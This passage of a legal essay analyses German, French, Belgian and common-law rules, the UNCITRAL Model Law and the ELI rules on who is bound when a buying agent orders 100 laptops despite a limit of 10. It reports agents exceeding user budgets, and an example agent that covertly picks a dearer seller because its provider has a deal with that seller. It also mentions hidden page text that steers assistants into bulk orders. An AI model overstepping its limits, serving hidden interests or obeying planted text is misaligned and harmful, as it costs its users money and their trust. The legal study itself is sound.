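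Müller's main objection is that risk allocation suits accidents, such as a robot breaking a vase, while contracts are supposed to bind people because they chose to be bound. He doesn't want an exception designed for mishaps to become the normal rule for online trade. He also worries about consumers, because businesses that run the agents and can avoid contracts may use their better technical knowledge to escape deals that turn out badly.

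### The signed blank form

Suppose Claire signs an order form, leaves the quantity blank and asks an assistant to write in 10. He writes 100 and sends it. German courts hold her to the completed form and don't let her avoid it for mistake. They reason from § 172 of the BGB, which protects people who rely on a written authority that the principal has handed over. The form looks like her finished declaration, and she made that appearance possible.

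Some writers treat starting an agent as signing a blank form that the software later fills in. This avoids the question of whether software can make a declaration, because even a human assistant who fills in the form performs only a factual act and makes no declaration of his own. On this view, Claire owes 80,000 euros.

Müller finds the result too harsh. Anyone who signs a half-empty sheet of paper has a clear warning of the risk, and the sheet can be filled in only once. An agent can fill in thousands of forms, and its manufacturer can change its behaviour with an update before the user can react. The person who signed the paper can also recover her loss from an assistant who disobeyed her, but a user can recover nothing from software. Finally, a dealer who knows he is contracting through software may need less protection than someone who receives an apparently complete letter.

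He also argues that people who sign blank forms usually have a particular deal in mind, while users of agents want a stream of transactions they haven't thought about individually. That is true of high-frequency trading, his main example, but less true of Claire, who had decided on the product, the price and the maximum number. Her case is therefore unusually close to that of a blank form. The main weakness is that the user can't escape the contract, even when the dealer knew he was dealing with software.

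### The agent as representative

Representation under § 164 seems to fit well. Claire sends out a helper who compares offers, chooses a seller and settles the terms, and the contract takes effect directly between her and the dealer. Under § 166, a court also looks at the representative's mistakes and knowledge, which makes sense if the representative made the decision.

But a representative makes his own declaration in the principal's name. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Rahmen von Art. 8 EGBGB* (Liebig 2020), a study of which country's law governs an AI representative's authority, sets out the orthodox objection to treating an AI system as a representative. AI systems have no legal capacity, and § 165 BGB requires a representative to have at least limited capacity to contract.

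Müller answers the first point by proposing partial legal capacity for AI agents. An agent would be a legal subject only to the extent that it can act as a representative. It would have no property or debts, unlike the "electronic person" that the European Parliament once suggested. He bases this on § 164, because the agent does what that provision expects a representative to do. He admits that this argument alone would be circular, since the provision applies only if the agent can already be a representative.

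He also gives an economic reason. A human representative may pursue his own interests, so the principal has to pay for supervision. An AI agent has no interests of its own, so she saves that cost. Legal systems have also extended legal capacity before when the economy needed it, for instance to the companies that raised capital for railways and factories. This shows that AI agents are useful, but not that they need legal capacity, because Claire saves the same supervision costs if the law treats the order as her own declaration.

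Riehm, one of the critics Müller discusses, rejects even partial capacity because it is hard to define where software begins and ends as a legal subject, and because legal sanctions can't deter it. Both reasons also count against full personality.

Müller argues by analogy with minors that an AI agent has limited capacity to contract. He sees an unintended gap in the code, because its drafters knew vending machines but couldn't have imagined software that formulates its own offers. He fills the gap by comparing functions. Within its field, an agent can gather information, weigh options and decide whether to conclude a deal, which in his view is the function of capacity to contract. The capacity is limited because the agent can use it only as a representative. The user sets the boundaries, much as parents do when they give a child pocket money to spend.

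Kainer and Förster see an obstacle in the lack of a threshold for software comparable to the seventh birthday, when a child's limited capacity begins. They think only the legislature could set one. The analogy to a child also relied on the narrow abilities of the agents available in 2023, and general-purpose agents have made that part less persuasive. Restricting the agent to acting as a representative still works, but the restriction comes from the role the law would give the agent rather than from any resemblance to a child.

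Linardatos would drop the requirement. In his view, § 165 mainly protects the principal from an unsuitable representative, and a user who knowingly chooses software doesn't need that protection. Müller disagrees, because the drafters of the code insisted that the representative makes the decision and so must be capable of forming a will. His reading is faithful to the drafters, but he then has to find a functional equivalent of will in software, whereas Linardatos can apply the rules by analogy without deciding whether software has such an equivalent.

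### When the agent goes beyond its authority

Even if the agent can represent Claire, it must also have had authority to order 100 laptops. According to Müller, she grants authority by starting the agent, and the agent's settings determine the scope of that authority. He expects the settings will usually cover all transactions of a certain kind. If Claire's agent had authority to buy laptops, and the limit of 10 was only an instruction about how to use that authority, she owes the 80,000 euros. If the limit was part of the authority, the agent exceeded it and she can in principle refuse to ratify the order.

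If Marc had placed the order, the dealer could then hold him personally liable under § 179, but the same claim against software with no assets is worthless. The overpriced estate in Gaius concerned the principal and the mandatary, but here the dealer goes unpaid, although he is an outsider who had no part in choosing or instructing the agent.

Schirmer closes the gap by arguing that the limit doesn't affect the dealer. He compares the agent to company representatives, whose authority the company can't restrict against outsiders because outsiders can't see its internal arrangements. On this view, Claire owes 80,000 euros. But statutes fix the scope of authority for company representatives and holders of a *Prokura*, and no statute does so for software. Müller also points out that the result is almost the same as under the blank-form approach.

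Kainer and Förster would make the user liable in the agent's place, but only for the dealer's reliance losses. Software can't exceed its limits deliberately, so they borrow the rule in § 179(2) that protects representatives who didn't know they lacked authority. If the dealer spent 1,200 euros delivering the laptops and taking them back, Claire would owe him 1,200 euros, not the price or his lost profit. This cap applies only if the dealer could tell he was dealing with software.

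Linardatos applies § 164 by analogy but not § 179, which he sees as protecting trust in a representative who is better placed than the other party to know the limits of his authority. A dealer who recognises that he is dealing with software can trust it to work properly, but can't treat it as a guarantor of its own authority. This is a good reason not to hold the agent liable, but it doesn't explain why the dealer should bear the loss. To recover it, the dealer would need another claim against Claire, perhaps for carelessness in configuring the agent.

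Müller thinks it would be an abuse of rights for Claire to refuse ratification. She would enjoy the savings from using software while leaving the dealer with a claim against something that owns nothing, much like a person who hides behind a penniless front man. He makes an exception where insurance or a separate fund covers the agent. But he then follows Kainer and Förster and limits her liability to reliance losses. This doesn't fit well with his first step, because it in effect allows her to refuse. If she may not refuse, the contract should stand and she should owe the full price.

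Riehm avoids the problem by treating the order as Claire's own declaration. Claire then has no representative who could exceed their authority, so § 179 doesn't apply. She owes 80,000 euros unless she can avoid the contract for mistake.

### Avoiding the contract for mistake

Köhler sorted errors in computer-made declarations into faulty data, faulty programs and faulty input, and Müller uses his scheme as the starting point for agents. If the agent ordered 100 laptops because an out-of-date staff list showed 100 employees, that is a mistake about the reasons for buying, which doesn't normally justify avoiding the contract unless the dealer deliberately supplied the false data. A faulty program that calculates the wrong number is usually treated the same way, as a miscalculation at the user's risk. If Claire typed 100 instead of 10, and the order counts as her own declaration, she has made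 an ordinary slip and can avoid the contract.

In the example, Claire typed 10 but 100 came out. The Federal Court of Justice decided a similar case in 2005, also about a laptop. An employee of an online shop entered a price of 2,650 euros, but a software fault changed it to 245 euros during the transfer to the website, and a customer ordered at that price. The court let the shop avoid the contract because the fault had distorted the shop's declaration on the way to the customer.

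Claire can argue that her agent distorted the number 10 in the same way. The dealer can answer that the shop's software was only supposed to transmit a price, while her agent was supposed to choose a quantity. Claire's argument seems stronger if she set a fixed limit, because the agent was then not free to choose a quantity above 10. Kollmann would likewise allow avoidance where an agent fails to carry out the will its user expressed in the settings. Müller objects that under § 166 the representative's mistakes count, not the principal's, but this objection fails if the order is Claire's own declaration.

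If she succeeds, she must compensate the dealer for his reliance losses under § 122, so she pays the same 1,200 euros as under Kainer and Förster's proposal. She must prove the mistake and act without undue delay once she discovers it. Requiring a mistake also removes much of the worry about cherry-picking, since a user who orders 10 laptops and then finds them cheaper elsewhere has not made a mistake of this kind.

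### France and Belgium

French law has no provision on whose declaration an AI agent makes, so the answer has to come from the general articles of the Civil Code. Under article 1113, a contract arises when an offer and an acceptance show the parties' will to be bound, which each party can express by a declaration or by unambiguous conduct. A court could treat Claire's decision to set up the agent and give it access to her account as such conduct, so that she contracts directly, using the software only as a means. Representation is harder to use because the representative has to be a person, although capacity to contract is less of an obstacle than in Germany, since French law lets a minor represent an adult.

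The rules on online orders don't change this much. Article 1127-2 requires the seller to let the customer check the order and the total price, and correct any errors, before confirming. If the dealer's website displayed a total of 80,000 euros, the dealer has probably complied even if only the agent processed it, because the customer only has to be given the chance to check. Businesses can also agree to exclude the rule.

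If Claire is a direct party, she may try to have the contract annulled for mistake. Article 1132 covers excusable mistakes about the essential qualities of what the other side must provide. The number of laptops is not one of their qualities, so she would do better to argue that she and the dealer never agreed on the contract's object. The dealer would reply that she chose to let software place orders without checking them.

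Apparent mandate gives the dealer another argument. The leading case is a 1962 decision of the full Court of Cassation, in which the head of a bank had signed a guarantee alone although the bank's rules required two signatures. The court held that a principal who was not at fault can still be bound if the third party's belief in the mandatary's powers was legitimate and the circumstances allowed the third party not to check the exact limits of those powers. Article 1156 now contains the rule on legitimate belief, but it too requires a representative, so a court could apply it to software only by analogy.

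Under that analogy, the dealer wouldn't need § 179 or anything like it, because Claire would owe him the price herself. They would dispute whether he should have checked. A wholesaler who receives orders for 100 laptops every day could reasonably accept this one. If the order was ten times larger than any Claire had placed before, a court might expect him to ask her first, as article 1158 allows.

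Belgium's Court of Cassation likewise accepted in 1988 that apparent mandate doesn't require fault. Article 1.8 of the new Belgian Civil Code, in force since 2023, requires that the appearance of authority be attributable to the principal and that the third party could reasonably rely on it. If courts extend the article to software, the dealer should easily show that the appearance is attributable to Claire, since she gave the agent her account and payment details. Reasonable reliance would be much harder to show if he knew her business had only four employees.

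## Do common-law agency and the new model rules give a different answer?

American lawyers also call Claire's software an agent, but it isn't one under their law of agency. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires both principals and agents to be persons, so a computer program can't be either. A comment classes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions unexpectedly, the legal consequences for its user are the same as for any other faulty tool.

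### Apparent authority without an agent

Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's former reporter (chief drafter), returned to the subject in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). She still sees an AI agent as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, not as the legal agent of either. Her reasons are that it cannot consent or pay damages, and much the same reasons rule software out as a mandatary. But she thinks parts of agency law might apply.

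If Claire presents the software to dealers as her purchasing department, a dealer may reasonably believe that it can order 100 laptops. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, she then can't rely on her private limit of 10. A principal is also taken to know whatever her agent knows that matters to the agent's duties, a rule called imputed knowledge. If the dealer's website mentions a battery recall and Claire's software processes the notice before ordering, she couldn't later complain that she hadn't known. DeMott thinks this rule could simplify litigation against people who use opaque software, but warns that it could attribute a great deal of knowledge to them.

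In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article, Mik (2026) agrees that AI agents are tools but doubts that either doctrine fits them. Apparent authority presupposes a third party who thinks he is dealing with both an agent and a principal. Someone who chats with a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks he is dealing with Amazon. The doctrine fits even less well if the software works invisibly in the background, or if two AI agents deal with each other. Mik also considers apparent authority redundant, because the user of a tool is liable anyway. The law developed its rule on knowledge for human memory, and what a neural network stores in its weights is hard to extract.

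Mik seems right that nobody needs apparent authority to decide whose order it was. The objection about knowledge is strong for what a model absorbed in training but weaker for the recall notice, because a log of the pages the software opened could prove that it had processed the notice.

Other common-law writers have proposed theories similar to the German ones, and Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes two. Scholz would treat algorithms as "constructive agents", which count as agents for making contracts but have no legal personality. This resembles Müller's partial legal capacity. Oliver argues that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an open offer on whatever terms the program proposes. This is like Biermann's vending machine, except that the price is not set in advance, and on this view Claire owes 80,000 euros.

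### Moffatt and Quoine

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's terms didn't allow this, and it refused to pay. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia took the airline's defence to be that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and had to answer for its own mistakes. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was just part of the website, and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars for the fare difference.

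The case supports Mik's point that customers see only one entity. But it helps little with the laptops, because the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving wrong information. It didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can conclude a contract on terms its operator never approved.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal, comes closer. Quoine ran a platform for trading cryptocurrencies, and a technical fault cut it off from outside market prices. B2C2's trading program fell back on a price its programmer had set for such situations. The fault also triggered automatic sales from other customers' accounts at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received about 250 times as much bitcoin as it would have at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

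Quoine relied on the rule that a contract is void if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew it. Nobody at B2C2 had been watching, so Quoine wanted the court to treat the program as a legal agent and attribute its "knowledge" to B2C2. The court looked at the programmer's state of mind instead, because the program was deterministic and did only what he had programmed it to do. He hadn't set the price to exploit anyone's mistake, so the trades stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

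If Claire is buying for her business, this rule releases her from the contract only if the dealer knew the order was a mistake. American courts can also release her if he had reason to know or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. If the dealer suspected nothing, German law may let her avoid the contract for mistake and pay only his 1,200 euros of reliance losses, an option the common law does not offer.

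Claire's position is worse still if the dealer's shop is automated too. A court following *Quoine* would ask what the shop's programmer knew, and he may have finished his work months before her order arrived. But that approach depends on the program being deterministic, so it's hard to apply to an AI agent whose developer can't predict what it will buy.

If Claire is buying as a consumer, perhaps to give laptops to relatives, a statute may matter more than these rules. British consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery, but American federal law has no general equivalent.

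### Loyalty as a design aim

An instrument can't owe a fiduciary duty, but several American writers think the duty of loyalty can still guide the people who design and regulate AI agents. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) combines agency law with the economics of principal-agent problems, which arise when people can't easily check on those acting for them. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should report back or whether it may delegate to other agents. Agency law has long dealt with such gaps for human agents.

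Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software that acts very fast, at large scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. He therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and settle who is liable for them.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, show that current methods of training AI models can miss disloyalty to the user. In their example, a user wants an item for less than 500 dollars. The agent finds it for 425 and for 450, and buys it for 450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. On a narrow reading, this agent could count as all three, since it did the job within budget, said nothing false and caused none of the harms that developers usually look for. A human agent who did this would have breached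 the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents explicitly to be loyal and to tell sellers whom they are buying for.

Desai and Riedl (2026) develop the idea in a longer article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look for ways to meet those goals in software, partly through APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. Suppose an agent is authorized to spend 100 dollars but spends 150. A human agent may have to pay back the extra 50, but a payment interface can refuse the transaction before any money moves. If Claire's bank had enforced a limit of 8,000 euros before the dealer accepted an order, he might never have shipped the 100 laptops.

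Training a model to be loyal often prevents losses better than a lawsuit does. But such a model may still buy from the 450-dollar seller, and a fiduciary duty gives the principal a claim when that happens. The principal then needs a person to claim against, and the best candidate is again the provider.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers remain "shadow principals" of the AI agents they sell. While an agent is supposedly working for the user, its developer has a lasting, extensive and mostly hidden influence on what it does, though not complete control. Agency law can deal with a person who openly serves two principals or secretly takes a bribe, but Lee thinks it lacks adequate tools for a firm whose influence is built into the agent. She would adapt agency law rather than abandon it.

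Her argument extends beyond the law of mandate, because a rule based on influence could also cover a firm that has agreed only to supply software. However, it is difficult to choose whom to hold responsible. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts and tool suppliers also shape an agent's behaviour.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise trade law between countries, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide that describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

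Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action "is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose". Under the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person needn't have known about the particular order, and can't escape attribution merely because the result was unexpected. The guide leaves agency law in place, so if Marc runs the software for Claire, article 7 may attribute its actions to him, and the ordinary rules on representation then decide whether she is bound.

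Attribution under the model rules only identifies the person behind the order. National contract law decides what that person owes, including whether she can rely on a mistake. The drafters considered adding a rule on how to establish a user's state of mind, perhaps from how the system was programmed and put into operation. They left this question, which arose in *Quoine*, to judges, so it remains open.

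Article 8, which countries may leave out, protects users from some unexpected actions. The dealer "is not entitled to rely on that action" if Claire couldn't reasonably have expected it and he also knew, or should have known, that she didn't. The article doesn't cover a user who types 100 by mistake, because the guide excludes human input errors.

Claire's limit of 10 helps with the first condition, but the dealer can reply that AI agents often ignore limits. Gilbert + Tobin mentions an experiment in which shopping agents paid well over the user's maximum in about 10% of purchases, and closer to 20% when the budget was in the middle of the range. A user who knows her agent fails this often can hardly call a failure unexpected. As agents become more reliable, their remaining errors become harder to foresee, so article 8 should protect users better.

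The second condition depends on what the dealer knew about Claire's business, much as reasonable reliance does under the French and Belgian rules on apparent authority.

If Claire meets both conditions, she owes nothing. German law could well produce the same result, because § 122 denies compensation to a dealer who should have noticed the mistake that lets her avoid the contract. If the dealer had no reason to suspect a mistake, article 8 doesn't help her, but German law may release her from the contract in return for 1,200 euros in compensation. Germany could enact the Model Law and keep this solution, since article 8 preserves other rules on mistake. A common-law country that enacted the Model Law would probably still hold her to the contract, although article 8 would help her more than *Quoine* does if the dealer overlooked an obvious error.

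The Model Law doesn't have a separate test for consumers. According to its guide, consumer-protection law is meant to apply alongside it. Article 8 would probably favour a private buyer, because few households need 100 laptops and a dealer should realise this. In the European Union, she can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and would usually pay only for sending the laptops back. A consumer in Germany who acts in time can therefore withdraw from this purchase whichever German theory applies. Attribution matters more once the 14 days are over, or for purchases without a right of withdrawal, such as made-to-measure goods and hotel rooms for fixed dates.

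### The European Law Institute's consumer rules

The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafts proposals for legal reform, adopted its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* in April 2025. They cover the purchase itself and, unlike UNCITRAL's rules, the consumer's contract with the supplier of the assistant.

The rules treat the assistant as a tool and attribute its actions to the consumer, with an exception in article 22. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), an account of a public presentation of the rules, attribution ends where the assistant's behaviour deviates from reasonable expectations. An order for 100 laptops from an assistant with a limit of 10 should count as such a deviation. Claire, buying as a consumer, would then not be bound, and she wouldn't need to prove a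 mistake or pay the dealer's 1,200 euros, as she might have to in Germany after the withdrawal period.

On this description, the result under article 22 depends on how the assistant behaved, whereas under article 8 of the Model Law it also depends on what the dealer should have known. An innocent dealer may therefore lose his contract under article 22, a concern that Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised at the presentation. The rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, which could allow the dealer to claim against the supplier. There is a good argument that the supplier should bear his loss, because it can test and correct the software and neither the dealer nor Claire can.

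Other articles are meant to prevent the loss. Under article 6, the supplier must let consumers confirm or object to contracts, or let them opt out of automated contracting. If Claire had seen a request to confirm 100 laptops for 80,000 euros, she would presumably have refused. Article 12 deals with conflicts of interest, and article 15 requires a supplier to warn users about trading partners it knows are problematic. These duties resemble a mandatary's duties of loyalty and information, but they apply to the supplier whether or not it has accepted a mandate. Tang therefore questioned whether the rules had really abandoned agency.

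The rules also address disclosure and the manipulation of assistants. If the dealer had hidden text on his product page that caused assistants to order laptops by the hundred, a rule against manipulation would apply directly, whereas the German law of deceit was written for cases where a human is deceived.

None of this helps Claire if she buys the laptops for her business. She may understand the software no better than a consumer does, but she has to rely on national law or on her contract with the dealer.

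### Terms for businesses, and the Commission

The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are drafting terms that businesses can put into such contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) makes each party responsible for its own system but offers ways to exempt unexpected outcomes. It is a working draft from May 2026 that the institute hasn't yet approved.

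Whether Claire is bound depends largely on how the parties define "unexpected". Suppose she and the dealer have a framework agreement that allows automated orders of up to 200 laptops. She must take the 100 if an outcome is unexpected only when it falls outside the agreement's limits, but not if it is unexpected whenever it departs from her own settings. German and French law differ in much the same way on whether a principal's private limit restricts her representative's authority. The draft also includes a third definition, based on what the parties could reasonably expect.

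The parties can then choose what follows from an unexpected order. Claire may be free automatically, or only if she promptly tells the dealer that she doesn't want it. Another version also lets her keep the order by promptly accepting it, as she might if laptop prices had just risen. This would give her a one-way option similar to the Proculian buyer's, though she would have little time to speculate because she must give notice promptly. The version that protects her least only lets her object and ask the dealer to review the order with her, so he can still insist on the contract.

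Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner turned to contract terms partly because they expect legislation to take time. The European Commission took part in the negotiations on the UNCITRAL Model Law and followed the European Law Institute's project as an observer. But Dirk Staudenmayer, who heads the Commission's unit for digital transition and judicial training, warned at the institute's presentation that some of the consumer rules may go too far and hold back innovation.

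Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2025), in *The Role of Soft Law in Digital Regulation*, also lists an EU pilot project on novel forms of contracting, and the Commission's study was due in 2026. A separate proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, would update consumer law. In its February 2026 report, *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, the think tank CERRE expected the Commission to present the proposal in the last quarter of the year. The report discusses digital contracts and subscriptions, the protection of minors, addictive design and personalisation. An act on those subjects might help Claire when she shops for her family, but probably not when she buys laptops for her firm.
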